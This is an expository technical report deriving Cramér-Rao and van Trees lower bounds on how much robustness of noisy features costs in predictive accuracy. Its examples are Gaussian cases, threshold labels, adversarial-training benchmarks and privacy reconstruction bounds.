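# Cramér-Rao and van Trees lower bounds on the accuracy cost of robustness

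## Background: estimation error, Fisher information and robustness

The Cramér-Rao inequality, published by C. R. Rao and Harald Cramér in the 1940s, limits how precisely anyone can estimate an unknown quantity from noisy data. The van Trees inequality is a Bayesian counterpart that covers estimators the Cramér-Rao inequality does not. Both use Fisher information, which measures how much the distribution of the data changes when the unknown quantity changes slightly.

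Fisher information is also useful in machine learning. A predictor is robust when small changes to its input barely change its output. Suppose the predictor works from an intermediate summary of the input, called a feature. If the feature's distribution barely changes when the input changes, the predictor is robust, but for the same reason the feature carries little information about which input produced it. Robustness may therefore reduce accuracy, and the Cramér-Rao and van Trees inequalities offer a way to compute a lower bound on the loss.

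### From target to prediction

Picture a hospital program that estimates the size of a tumour from a scan. The true diameter in millimetres is the target Y. The scan, a long list of pixel values, is the input X. The program boils the scan down to a few numbers and adds a little random noise to them, which gives the feature T. A last step turns T into a prediction Ŷ. The order is

Y → X → T → Ŷ

and the arrows mean that each item depends on the earlier ones only through its immediate neighbour. T has no access to the tumour except by way of the scan, and the last step has no access to the scan except by way of T.

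The mean squared error of the prediction is the average of (Y − Ŷ)², so a miss of 3 mm costs nine times as much as a miss of 1 mm. Among all rules for turning T into a prediction, the best by this measure is the conditional average E[Y|T], meaning the average diameter over all cases that share the observed T. Its error is the minimum mean squared error:

mmse(Y|T) = E(Y − E[Y|T])²

If T is pure noise, the best prediction is the overall average diameter, and mmse(Y|T) equals the variance of Y. Predicting from the whole scan X gives an error of mmse(Y|X), which is zero only if the scan determines the diameter exactly. For any feature T, mmse(Y|T) lies between these two values, and mmse(Y|T) − mmse(Y|X) is the accuracy lost by predicting from T instead of X. Similarly, mmse(X|T) is the smallest mean squared error, summed over pixels, of any reconstruction of the scan from T.

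### Adversarial perturbations and the price of resisting them

An adversarial perturbation is a small change δ to an input, of size at most ε, chosen to make a model err. Under the ℓ∞ norm, ε limits the change in each pixel, while under the ℓ2 norm it limits the Euclidean length of the whole change. Image benchmarks often set ε to 4/255 or 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, which is four or eight of the 255 brightness steps in each colour channel.

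For a model f and a loss ℓ, the standard risk is the average loss on unchanged inputs, E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]. The adversarial risk is the average loss when every input moves in the most harmful permitted way:

E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(f(X + δ), Y) ]

Adversarial risk is never below standard risk, because δ = 0 is an allowed perturbation. The usual way to lower adversarial risk is adversarial training, which searches for the worst perturbation of each example and then trains the model on the perturbed example.

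Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that a model with low adversarial risk must sometimes give up standard accuracy, which does not follow from the definitions alone. They proved this with a simple distribution. The label is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One coordinate of the input equals the label 95% of the time. The other d coordinates are Gaussian with variance 1 and mean η times the label, where η = 3/√d is large enough. If d = 10,000, then η = 0.03. Each Gaussian coordinate barely predicts the label by itself, but their average has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign matches the label more than 99% of the time. If an adversary shifts each of these coordinates by 0.06 against the label, the mean of the average changes from 0.03 to −0.03 times the label, and the same classifier is wrong more than 99% of the time. The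 95% coordinate is always ±1, so a shift this small cannot change its sign.

The theorem covers every classifier on this distribution. If the standard error rate is at most q, then accuracy under attack is at most 19q. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy therefore has at most 19% accuracy under attack, while one that uses only the reliable coordinate has 95% accuracy with or without an attack. More training data would not help, because the tradeoff comes from the distribution itself.

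Researchers dispute how far this carries over to photographs. Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed a task on which no classifier is both robust and very accurate, and humans seem to be a counterexample for images. They reply that humans score below models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models exploit brittle cues that people ignore. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, prove that with a rich enough class of classifiers the robust decision boundary stays within a distance of order √ε or ε of the boundary of the Bayes classifier, the one with the lowest possible standard error. They attribute earlier incompatibility results to classes that were too simple. They measure the distance between boundaries rather than the share of wrong labels, so a guarantee of order ε is compatible with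 a large loss of accuracy. In the example above, shifts of 0.06 in 10,000 coordinates add up to a Euclidean length of 6, which is the full distance between the centres of the two classes in those coordinates. Learning from a finite sample also creates tension between robustness and accuracy. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) studies methods that must keep their excess standard risk within a budget, and identifies a regime in which a looser budget reduces the part of the adversarial risk that the attack contributes.

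Robust image classifiers are still much less accurate than ordinary ones on unchanged images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 robust classifiers with ordinary ones. On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories, the 30 robust models average 8.5 points less accuracy on unchanged images than ordinary models of the same architecture. On CIFAR-100, a set of tiny images in 100 categories, the gap is 14 points at ε = 8/255, though only ten models there have an exact architectural match. These averages are rough, because the newest model in the comparison dates from 2024 and Bunzel took the ordinary accuracies from published sources instead of retraining the models under one protocol. Attacks reduce the accuracy of robust models further. The most robust ImageNet model classifies 78.80% of unchanged images correctly and 62.12% under AutoAttack, a standard battery of four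 attacks, at ε = 4/255. Individual models vary a good deal. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports one robust classifier with 79.1% accuracy on 1,000 unchanged ImageNet images and 53.1% under AutoAttack.

A lower bound applies to every training method, so it could settle whether a better one would close the gap, which benchmarks like these cannot do.

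### Score, Fisher information and the Cramér-Rao inequality

Let the data T have a density p(t; θ) that depends on an unknown number θ. The score is the derivative of the log density with respect to θ:

s = ∂/∂θ log p(T; θ)

The score s gives the relative rate at which the observed data become more or less likely as θ changes. At the true θ, the score averages to zero because the density integrates to one for every θ. The Fisher information I(θ) is the average of s². When it is low, many neighbouring values of θ fit the data about equally well.

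An estimator g(T) is unbiased if its average equals θ for every θ. The Cramér-Rao inequality puts a floor under its variance:

Var(g(T)) ≥ 1/I(θ)

The proof starts by differentiating E[g(T)] = θ with respect to θ, which gives E[g(T)·s] = 1. Since the score s has mean zero, its covariance with the estimator g(T) is 1. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, a squared covariance cannot exceed the product of the two variances, so 1 ≤ Var(g(T))·I(θ). The one delicate step is moving the derivative inside the average, which requires a density that varies smoothly with θ and whose support does not depend on θ.

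For n independent Gaussian observations Tᵢ with mean θ and known standard deviation σ, the score is the sum of the deviations (Tᵢ − θ) divided by σ². Its variance, the Fisher information, is n/σ², so no unbiased estimator of the mean has a variance below σ²/n. The sample average attains this bound. With σ = 2 and n = 100, the Fisher information is 25, the lower bound on the variance is 0.04, and the standard error of the sample average is 0.2.

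Unbiasedness is a serious restriction, though. *Bounding the Invertibility of Privacy-preserving Instance Encoding using Fisher Information* (Maeng, Guo et al., 2023) studies how well an attacker can reconstruct private data from a feature, and gives a simple example of the problem. An attacker who ignores the feature and always guesses the mean of the data has a mean squared error equal to the variance of the data, however small the Fisher information is. When the feature is almost pure noise, this error is far below the Cramér-Rao bound. The bound doesn't apply to a constant guess, which is biased, but a bound that such a guess can beat is of little use for prediction. The van Trees inequality fixes this by accounting for what one knows before seeing the data.

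### The input as the unknown quantity

Pensia, Jog and Loh (2019), in *Extracting robust and accurate features via a robust information bottleneck*, applied this machinery to features by letting the input X play the part of θ. Each input x picks out a distribution p(t|x) for the feature. The score becomes a vector with one entry per pixel, and its average squared length is the sensitivity of the feature:

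Φ(T|X) = E‖∇ₓ log p(T|X)‖²

The average is over both the noise in T and the inputs. If Φ(T|X) is small, a slight change to the scan barely affects the distribution of T for typical inputs. *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in Private (Deep) Learning* (2022) interprets Fisher information the same way in a related problem, where the output is a trained model and the unknown is one of its training examples. Zero Fisher information there means that the output reveals nothing about the example.

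A separate quantity, the prior information, concerns the input alone:

J(X) = E‖∇ log p(X)‖²

J(X) is the Fisher information of the input's own density, and it measures how much one knows about X before seeing any feature. For a Gaussian input with variance τ², it equals 1/τ² per coordinate, so tightly clustered inputs have a large J(X). It is infinite for a density with a hard edge, such as the uniform density on an interval, and by convention for discrete inputs too. Real images have no smooth density, so Hwang, Li and Maeng (2026), in *Spectrum-Aware Bounds on Invertibility for Privacy-Enhancing Instance Encoding*, follow Maeng and colleagues in adding a small amount of Gaussian noise to every image before they compute anything.

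### Why the feature needs noise

An ordinary neural network is deterministic, meaning that the same scan always gives the same feature T = f(X). Given X = x, T can only equal f(x), so it has no conditional density and there is no log density to differentiate.

A small slope does not make a feature robust unless there is noise to hide the change in the feature. For example, T = X/1000 moves by only 0.001 when the input changes by 1, but multiplying it by 1000 recovers the input exactly. Pensia and colleagues prove more generally that a smooth, invertible transformation of T leaves Φ(T|X) unchanged, so rescaling a feature cannot make it more robust.

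Now add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, so that T = f(X) + σZ, where Z is standard Gaussian. The sensitivity becomes

Φ(T|X) = E‖Df(X)‖² / σ²

where Df(x) is the matrix of slopes of f at x and ‖·‖² adds up the squares of its entries. For a linear feature T = aX + σZ in one dimension this is a²/σ², a signal-to-noise ratio. With a = 1/1000 and σ = 1, the sensitivity is one millionth. The natural unbiased estimate of X is 1000·T, and its variance is one million, exactly the Cramér-Rao floor. As σ shrinks towards zero the sensitivity grows without limit, unless f is flat.

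Φ(T|X) depends on the units of X. Recording an input in centimetres instead of millimetres makes a unit change in it move the feature ten times as far, which raises Φ(T|X) by a factor of 100. This scaling is appropriate because the perturbation size ε is in the same units.

The noise need not be Gaussian. Pensia and colleagues also treat a binary feature that equals +1 with probability q(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−w·x)). Its sensitivity at x is ‖w‖²·q(x)·(1 − q(x)), which is largest where q(x) = 1/2. As w gets longer, the feature approaches a hard yes-or-no classifier. The sensitivity then vanishes away from the decision boundary, but near the boundary it grows so fast that its average over inputs diverges whenever inputs have positive density there, so the theory does not cover hard classifiers either.

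To make the bound apply to a neural network, Maeng and colleagues replace the parts that have kinks with smooth ones (GELU for ReLU, average pooling for max pooling) and add Gaussian noise to the output. As Hwang and colleagues point out, many networks in use add no noise, and the bound on reconstruction error falls to zero as the noise level σ does.

### Reading the inequality as a trade-off

Pensia and colleagues wanted features that are useful and insensitive together, so they proposed to minimise mmse(Y|T) plus a multiple of Φ(T|X), one version of what they call the robust information bottleneck. Part of their motivation was the van Trees inequality, which for a one-dimensional input reads

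mmse(X|T) ≥ 1/(Φ(T|X) + J(X))

Lower sensitivity makes the right-hand side of the inequality larger, which they summarized as high robustness leading to lower accuracy. Maeng and colleagues use the same inequality but want the error to be large, because in their setting the attacker is doing the estimating.

The inequality bounds the error in recovering X, which is the goal in the privacy problem. Prediction requires recovering Y, so the inequality alone does not establish a trade-off between robustness and predictive accuracy. A feature can be useless for reconstructing a scan pixel by pixel and still give the tumour's diameter to within a millimetre, because most of the differences between scans have nothing to do with the tumour. Pensia and colleagues offer the inequality as motivation for their penalty, not as a theorem about Y. Deriving such a theorem from it would require an assumption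 about how Y depends on X.

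## How the van Trees inequality turns low sensitivity into error

Harry van Trees published his inequality in 1968, deriving it by imitating the proof of the Cramér-Rao inequality. According to *The van Trees inequality in the spirit of Hájek and Le Cam* (Gassiat and Stoltz, 2024), few statisticians knew of it until *Applications of the van Trees inequality* (Gill and Levit, 1995) used it to give elementary proofs of limits on estimation from large samples. In such proofs, the statistician chooses a convenient prior. For features, the prior is the actual distribution of the inputs, such as hospital scans, and can't be chosen. The inequality's conditions on the prior therefore matter more here than in statistics.

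### The proof in one dimension

Let p(x, t) = p(x)·p(t|x) be the joint density of a one-dimensional input and its feature, and let g(T) be any estimate of X computed from T. As in the Cramér-Rao proof, the idea is to find a score whose covariance with the estimation error is 1. The score this time is the derivative in x of the log joint density:

U = ∂/∂x log p(X, T) = ∂/∂x log p(X) + ∂/∂x log p(T|X)

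Squaring U and averaging gives J(X) from the prior's term, Φ(T|X) from the feature's term, and twice the average of their product. That product averages to zero, because at any fixed x the prior's term is a constant and the feature's score has mean zero over t. So

E[U²] = Φ(T|X) + J(X)

Now multiply U by the estimation error g(T) − X and average. A density times the derivative of its logarithm is the derivative of the density, so

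E[(g(T) − X)·U] = ∫∫ (g(t) − x)·∂p(x, t)/∂x dx dt

Fix t and integrate by parts over x. The boundary term is (g(t) − x)·p(x, t) at the two ends of the range of x, and it vanishes if the density falls to zero there fast enough. This leaves minus the integral of p(x, t) times the derivative of g(t) − x in x. The derivative is −1, so what remains is the integral of p(x, t) over x, and integrating over t as well gives

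E[(g(T) − X)·U] = 1

Since U has mean zero, this average is a covariance. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then gives 1 ≤ E[(g(T) − X)²]·(Φ(T|X) + J(X)). This holds for every g, including the best one, E[X|T], so

mmse(X|T) ≥ 1/(Φ(T|X) + J(X))

### Where the conditions come in

Integration by parts requires p(x) and p(t|x) to be absolutely continuous in x, meaning that each equals the integral of its derivative, so neither can have jumps. Suppose T = X + V, where V is uniform noise between 0 and 1. Then p(t|x) is constant wherever it is positive, so the score is zero and the formula for Φ(T|X) gives zero. Yet T locates X to within an interval of length 1. If X is widely spread, a bound computed from that zero would be far above the true error.

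The van Trees inequality still applies when the network's function has kinks. A ReLU network computes a continuous, piecewise linear function, so with Gaussian noise added to its output, the density of the noisy output is absolutely continuous in the input x. The smooth replacements for ReLU that Maeng and colleagues use ensure that the score exists at every input, but the inequality requires it only at almost every input.

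The prior density must vanish at any finite edge for the boundary term to be zero. For an input uniform on [0, 1], the log density has derivative zero inside the interval, so a calculation that ignores the edges gives J(X) = 0. If T is pure noise, Φ(T|X) is also zero and the bound would be infinite, even though always guessing 1/2 gives a mean squared error of 1/12. Setting J(X) to infinity for such inputs avoids the contradiction but reduces the bound to zero.

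The cross term vanishes only if the derivative of p(t|x) with respect to x integrates to zero over t. This follows from exchanging the derivative and the integral, as in the Cramér-Rao proof. Aras, Lee and colleagues (2019) call this a standard condition in *A Family of Bayesian Cramér-Rao Bounds, and Consequences for Log-Concave Priors*. It holds for Gaussian noise added to a smooth function with bounded slope.

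Gassiat and Stoltz show that individual densities can be less regular than Gill and Levit assumed. They require the square root of p(t|x) to be differentiable in x in the mean-square sense at almost every x, and the probability of each event to be absolutely continuous in x. These conditions suffice because they integrate over the data first and the unknown quantity second, the reverse of Gill and Levit's order. This matters for unusual statistical models, but their theorem still requires the prior density to vanish at finite boundary points, so it does not cover a prior with a hard edge.

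### Why bias is no escape

In the Cramér-Rao proof, the covariance of 1 comes from differentiating E[g(T)] = θ, which holds only for unbiased estimators. In the van Trees proof, the 1 comes from differentiating −x. The estimate g(t) does not depend on x, so its derivative with respect to x is zero whether or not g is biased.

Gassiat and Stoltz go further and show that the van Trees inequality is itself a Cramér-Rao inequality, for a different unknown. Slide the joint distribution of X and T along the x-axis by an unknown amount α, leaving T alone. The difference X − g(T) then has mean α plus a constant, so after subtracting the constant it is an unbiased estimate of α, whatever g is. The Fisher information about α is E[U²]. The Cramér-Rao inequality therefore bounds the variance of X − g(T), and adding the squared mean gives a slightly stronger result:

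E[(g(T) − X)²] ≥ (E[g(T) − X])² + 1/(Φ(T|X) + J(X))

The best estimator's errors average to zero, so the extra term is zero and the bound on mmse(X|T) does not improve. But a predictor that overestimates by 2 on average has a mean squared error of at least 4 plus the van Trees bound.

It also helps to separate the error into variance and squared bias. Let s be the average slope, as x changes, of the mean estimate E[g(T)|X = x]. An unbiased estimator has s = 1 and a constant guess has s = 0. Two applications of the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, one with the feature's score and one with the prior's, give

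average variance ≥ s²/Φ(T|X)

average squared bias ≥ (1 − s)²/J(X)

The sum of the two right-hand sides is smallest at s = Φ(T|X)/(Φ(T|X) + J(X)), where it equals the van Trees bound, 1/(Φ(T|X) + J(X)). An estimator that follows the input closely has higher variance when the feature is insensitive, while one that ignores the feature has higher bias. *The randomization by Wishart laws and the Fisher information* (Letac, 2022) splits the inequality into the same two parts in matrix form.

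### A Gaussian example

Let X be Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and let T = aX + Z, where Z is independent noise with the same distribution. Then Φ(T|X) = a² and J(X) = 1, so the van Trees bound is 1/(1 + a²).

The best estimator is E[X|T] = aT/(1 + a²). Its error is (aZ − X)/(1 + a²), and the mean square of this error is (1 + a²)/(1 + a²)² = 1/(1 + a²), which equals the bound. The natural unbiased estimator, T/a, has a mean squared error of 1/a².

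| a | Sensitivity | van Trees bound | Error of best estimator | Error of T/a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

At a = 0.5 the unbiased estimator has an error of 4, while ignoring T and guessing zero gives an error of 1. The best estimator shrinks its estimates heavily towards zero, so its average estimate at input x is only 0.2x. At a = 3 its average estimate is 0.9x, and the unbiased estimator is almost as good.

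The bound is exact here because the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality is an equality when, and only when, the two quantities in it are proportional. So the condition is that the score U equals a constant times the estimation error. In this example

U = −X + a(T − aX) = (1 + a²)·(aT/(1 + a²) − X)

and the constant is 1 + a².

### Sensitivity as a gain in information

The joint density also factors the other way, as p(t)·p(x|t). Since p(t) does not involve x, U is the derivative in x of log p(X|T) as well. Let J(X|T) be the Fisher information of the input's density given T = t, averaged over t. Then E[U²] = J(X|T). The proof above found that E[U²] is also Φ(T|X) + J(X), and equating the two gives

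Φ(T|X) = J(X|T) − J(X)

Pensia and colleagues prove the same identity for any number of coordinates by taking second derivatives of the two factorizations and averaging. The identity says that a feature's sensitivity equals the amount by which seeing the feature raises the Fisher information of the input's distribution. Φ(T|X) is defined by how the feature responds to small changes in the input, while the right-hand side measures how much seeing the feature helps locate the input.

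The identity turns the van Trees inequality into mmse(X|T) ≥ 1/J(X|T). Equality holds when U is a constant c times the estimation error, which means that the derivative of log p(x|t) with respect to x is c·(g(t) − x). Only a Gaussian density with mean g(t) and variance 1/c has this derivative. So the bound is exact when X given T = t is Gaussian with the same variance for every t, and is strictly below the true error otherwise.

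This can also hold when X is not Gaussian. Suppose X comes with equal probability from a Gaussian centred at 2 or one centred at −2, both with variance 1, so its density has two humps. Let T be the binary feature of Pensia and colleagues with w = 4, which equals +1 with probability 1/(1 + exp(−4x)) and −1 otherwise. Given T = +1, X is exactly Gaussian around 2, and given T = −1, it is exactly Gaussian around −2. The van Trees bound and the true error are both 1, compared with a variance of 5 for X. If w were slightly different, the two conditional densities would no longer be Gaussian and the bound would fall below the true error.

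### Inputs with many coordinates

For an input with d coordinates, U is a vector with d entries and each information quantity becomes a d × d matrix. Let F be the average Fisher matrix of the feature, E[∇ₓ log p(T|X) ∇ₓ log p(T|X)ᵀ], and let J be the corresponding matrix for the prior, E[∇ log p(X) ∇ log p(X)ᵀ]. Their traces are the scalars Φ(T|X) and J(X), respectively.

The argument in one dimension carries over coordinate by coordinate. The cross terms vanish, so E[UUᵀ] = F + J. Integrating by parts gives E[(g(T) − X)Uᵀ] = I, the identity matrix, because the derivative of −xⱼ in xᵢ is −1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. Now consider the vector

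r = g(T) − X − (F + J)⁻¹U

Multiplying out E[rrᵀ] and substituting these two averages leaves E[(g(T) − X)(g(T) − X)ᵀ] − (F + J)⁻¹. The trace of E[rrᵀ] is an average squared length and so cannot be negative. Hence

mmse(X|T) ≥ tr (F + J)⁻¹

A simpler but weaker bound uses only the traces. If λ₁, …, λ_d are the eigenvalues of F + J, then the sum of the 1/λᵢ is at least d² divided by the sum of the λᵢ, so

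mmse(X|T) ≥ d²/(Φ(T|X) + J(X))

The two bounds agree only when all the eigenvalues are equal, meaning that there is the same amount of information about the input in every direction. Suppose X has two independent Gaussian coordinates of variance 1, and the feature measures the first with a² = 99 and ignores the second. The matrix bound is 1/100 + 1 = 1.01, which is the true error. The trace bound is 4/101, or about 0.04. A feature built to measure a tumour ignores most of the ways scans differ, so the trace bound could be just as loose for it.

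For an input with d coordinates, the one-dimensional bound that Pensia and colleagues print, 1/(Φ(T|X) + J(X)), is still true but is weaker than the trace bound by a factor of d². For 28 × 28 pixel images, like the handwritten digits in their experiments, that factor is 784², or about 615,000. Maeng and colleagues avoid the problem by averaging over coordinates. Their bound looks like the scalar inequality, but with the average error per coordinate on the left and the average information per coordinate on the right.

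A test of the van Trees bound used artificial Gaussian data with 784 independent coordinates, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. The encoder projected each input at random into 10,000 dimensions and added Gaussian noise. The error of an unbiased reconstruction attack matched the Cramér-Rao bound. A second attack also used the known distribution of the inputs, and its error fell below the Cramér-Rao bound. The van Trees bound held for both attacks. The prior information is 1/0.05² = 400 per coordinate, so the van Trees bound cannot exceed 0.0025, the variance of a coordinate.

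### The entropy version

Squared error is only one measure of how much T leaves unknown about X. Another is the conditional entropy h(X|T), the average of −log p(X|T), which is large when the possible inputs given T spread over a wide region. For a one-dimensional input, Efroimovich (1979), in *Information Contained in a Sequence of Observations*, proved that

exp(2h(X|T))/(2πe) ≥ 1/(Φ(T|X) + J(X))

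The left-hand side of Efroimovich's inequality is the variance of a Gaussian with entropy h(X|T). A Gaussian has the largest entropy of any distribution with a given variance, so the left-hand side is at most mmse(X|T), and the van Trees inequality follows. The gap between the left-hand side and mmse(X|T) is large when the feature leaves a few candidate values of X that are far apart. If T determines X up to its sign, and X is usually far from zero, the squared error is large but the entropy is low. Efroimovich's inequality then implies that Φ(T|X) + J(X) is large, which can't be inferred from the squared error alone.

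The result remained obscure. Aras and colleagues wrote forty years later that they could find no statement of it outside the Russian literature. They derive it from the Gaussian logarithmic Sobolev inequality, which says that a distribution's entropy relative to a standard Gaussian is at most half its Fisher information relative to that Gaussian. They apply this to the distribution of X given each value of T, average over T, and then rescale X to get the strongest result. For d coordinates they obtain

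exp(2h(X|T)/d)/(2πe) ≥ d/(Φ(T|X) + J(X))

Pensia and colleagues use this to limit the mutual information I(X;T) = h(X) − h(X|T), which measures how much T reduces uncertainty about X:

I(X;T) ≤ h(X) − (d/2)·log(2πe·d/(Φ(T|X) + J(X)))

Bounded sensitivity therefore implies bounded mutual information I(X;T), provided that h(X) and J(X) are finite. The paper builds on the information bottleneck, a method for finding features T that have low I(X;T) but still predict Y. Penalising Φ(T|X) also limits I(X;T), so the separate penalty on I(X;T) can be dropped. In the scalar Gaussian example, the limit equals the mutual information, ½·log(1 + a²), which is 0.11, 0.35 and 1.15 nats for a = 0.5, 1 and 3. Once Φ(T|X) is large, doubling it raises the limit by only about 0.35 nats, or half a bit.

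The limit can be far too loose when the coordinates of X have very different scales. For two independent Gaussian coordinates with standard deviations of 1 and 0.01, and a feature that is pure noise, the mutual information is zero but the limit is 3.9. Efroimovich's own version for several coordinates uses the determinant of F + J instead of its trace, and correctly gives zero here.

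## From recovering the input to predicting a target

A bound on mmse(X|T) by itself implies nothing about mmse(Y|T). Maeng and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for privacy, where a large reconstruction error does not necessarily stop an attacker from inferring some property of the input. Bounding the target's error requires isolating the part of the target that T can lose and applying the van Trees inequality to that part instead of to X.

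### Splitting the error

Let m(x) = E[Y|X = x] be the regression function, the average target over all cases with input x. For a scan x, it is the average diameter of the tumours that could have produced that scan. The error of the best prediction from T is then a sum of two errors:

Y − E[Y|T] = (Y − m(X)) + (m(X) − E[m(X)|T])

This works because Y reaches T only through X. Anyone who already has X learns nothing more about Y from T, so E[Y|T] = E[m(X)|T]. It also follows that Y − m(X) averages to zero for every fixed pair of values of X and T, and so does its product with the other bracket. Squaring and averaging therefore gives

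mmse(Y|T) = E Var(Y|X) + mmse(m(X)|T)

E Var(Y|X) equals mmse(Y|X) and does not depend on the feature T. The accuracy lost by predicting Y from T instead of X is exactly mmse(m(X)|T), so pixels that do not affect m(X) no longer matter. If predicting from the whole scan leaves an error of 4 mm² and predicting from the feature leaves 5 mm², then the feature recovers m(X) with an error of 1 mm².

### The van Trees inequality for a function of the input

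Gill and Levit extend the inequality to functions of the unknown quantity with almost no extra work. In the proof for X, integration by parts moved the derivative onto x and produced a 1. With m(X) in place of X, the derivative falls on m and produces its average slope:

E[(g(T) − m(X))·U] = E[m′(X)]

The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then gives

mmse(m(X)|T) ≥ (E[m′(X)])²/(Φ(T|X) + J(X))

The function m must be absolutely continuous, and m(x)·p(x) must vanish at any finite edge.

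For an input with many coordinates, the average of (g(T) − m(X))·U is the vector E[∇m]. Applying the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality to the combination of the entries of U that gives the largest bound yields

mmse(m(X)|T) ≥ E[∇m]ᵀ(F + J)⁻¹E[∇m]

Gassiat and Stoltz prove the matrix form, which covers several targets at once.

The vector E[∇m] gives the change in the expected target per unit change in each pixel, averaged over inputs. Doubling this vector quadruples the bound. The matrix F + J is the information about the input from the feature and the prior together. Because the bound uses the inverse of this matrix, it is large when the target varies along directions about which there is little information.

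To see the trade-off with robustness, write E[∇m] as c·u, where u is a vector of length 1 and c is the average slope in that direction. The bound is at least c²/(uᵀFu + uᵀJu), which uses only the information along u. Since uᵀFu cannot exceed the total sensitivity Φ(T|X),

mmse(Y|T) − mmse(Y|X) ≥ c²/(Φ(T|X) + uᵀJu)

Pensia and colleagues motivated their penalty by the van Trees inequality for X, and this bound is the counterpart for Y. It holds for every feature and every predictor computed from the feature, but it is informative only when c is not zero. Suppose the expected diameter rises by 2 mm per unit along u, and uᵀJu = 1. A feature with sensitivity 3 then adds at least 1 mm² to the mean squared error, and one with sensitivity 1 adds at least 2 mm².

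Irrelevant coordinates do not weaken this bound. Let X have 784 independent standard Gaussian coordinates, let the target be the first of them, X₁, and let T = 3X₁ + Z. The bound is 1/(9 + 1) = 0.1, which equals the true error. Using the total prior information J(X) = 784 instead of the information along u would lower the bound to 1/793, or about 0.0013.

The slope can also change how fast the error shrinks as data accumulate. Gill and Levit consider estimating θ^α, where 0 < α < 1, from n Gaussian observations with mean θ ≥ 0. The slope of θ^α grows without limit as θ approaches zero. They use priors that concentrate closer to zero as n grows to show that no estimator's worst-case root mean squared error can shrink faster than n^(−α/2), which is slower than the usual n^(−1/2). For a square root (α = 1/2) and n = 10,000, these rates are 0.1 and 0.01, up to constants.

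### From squared error to wrong labels

The goal in classification is usually a low error rate rather than a small squared error. Pensia and colleagues relate the two goals through the conditional entropy H(Y|T), citing a theorem that puts an upper limit on the error rate when the entropy is low. Proving that robustness reduces accuracy requires a lower limit on the error rate, which a short argument gives when the label is 0 or 1.

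Let q be the probability that Y = 1 given the observed T, and let r be the smaller of q and 1 − q. The best classifier picks the likelier label and errs with probability r. The best squared-error prediction is q itself, with an error of q(1 − q) = r(1 − r). Since r is at most 1/2, the factor 1 − r lies between 1/2 and 1. Averaging over T gives

mmse(Y|T) ≤ best error rate ≤ 2·mmse(Y|T)

The error rate is near the lower end when T almost settles the label and near the upper end when the label is close to a coin toss. Combined with the split above, this means that

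best error rate ≥ E Var(Y|X) + E[∇m]ᵀ(F + J)⁻¹E[∇m]

This is a lower bound on the total error rate, not on the extra errors that the feature causes. The distinction matters when labels are noisy. Suppose the probability of label 1 is 0.6 for half the inputs and 0.8 for the other half. The best rule is then to always predict 1, which is wrong 30% of the time whether the feature preserves all of the input or none of it. Losing the input entirely therefore causes no extra errors, but it raises the minimum squared error from 0.20 to 0.21. If the input determines the label, the best error rate from X is zero, so the bound also applies to the extra errors.

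### A label with a sharp threshold

Let X be standard Gaussian, let Y = 1 if X > 0 and 0 otherwise, and let T = aX + Z, where Z is standard Gaussian noise. The figures for this example were calculated for this report and do not come from a published source.

The regression function is now a step from 0 to 1. It has no slope at zero and is flat everywhere else, so the inequality does not apply directly. Replace it with a ramp that climbs steadily from 0 at −h to 1 at h. The ramp has slope 1/(2h) for inputs between −h and h, so its average slope is the probability of that interval divided by its length. As h shrinks, this ratio tends to the density of X at zero, 1/√(2π), or about 0.4. Meanwhile the mean squared difference between the ramp and the step tends to zero, and so does the difference between their minimum errors. The bound therefore survives the limit. With Φ(T|X) = a² and J(X) = 1,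 it becomes

mmse(Y|T) ≥ 1/(2π(1 + a²))

The true error has a formula too. Since Y is 0 or 1 with equal probability, mmse(Y|T) = 1/2 − E[q²]. The quantity E[q²] is the probability that two inputs, drawn independently given the same T, are both positive. Two such inputs are jointly Gaussian with correlation a²/(1 + a²), and the standard formula for two Gaussian variables gives

mmse(Y|T) = 1/4 − arcsin(a²/(1 + a²))/(2π)

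The best classifier predicts 1 when T > 0. It errs when X and T have opposite signs, which happens with probability arctan(1/a)/π.

| a | Sensitivity | van Trees bound | True mmse(Y\|T) | Best error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.080 | 0.167 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 9 | 0.016 | 0.072 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.0016 | 0.022 | 0.032 |

The bound is valid but gets steadily looser as a grows. The true error rate is about 3 times the bound at a = 1 and 20 times the bound at a = 10. When a is large, the feature leaves doubt only about inputs within roughly 1/a of the threshold. The classifier does little better than guess on these inputs, and their share is proportional to 1/a, so the error rate falls like 1/a. The bound falls like 1/a², which is the right rate for a target that changes gradually with X.

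### Classes with a gap between them

The average slope for a sharp threshold is the density of inputs at the threshold. When the input has many coordinates, E[∇m] adds up the density along the decision boundary, with each contribution pointing perpendicular to the boundary, towards label 1. If no inputs lie near the boundary, E[∇m] is zero and the bound does not require any loss of accuracy.

This conclusion is valid because Gassiat and Stoltz allow the unknown quantity to range over several disconnected intervals, provided its density vanishes at the edges. The feature T = Y shows that the conclusion is also correct. Within each class, a small change of input leaves T unchanged, so its average sensitivity is zero, yet it predicts the label perfectly. Low sensitivity therefore does not always reduce accuracy.

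Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) make the same point about perturbations of a definite size in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. Suppose that inputs from different classes are always at least 2r apart. Their classifier assigns each input to the nearest class. An input from class y starts at distance 0 from y and at least 2r from every other class. A perturbation shorter than r changes each distance by less than r, so y remains the nearest class. The classifier is therefore perfectly accurate on clean inputs and on inputs perturbed by less than r.

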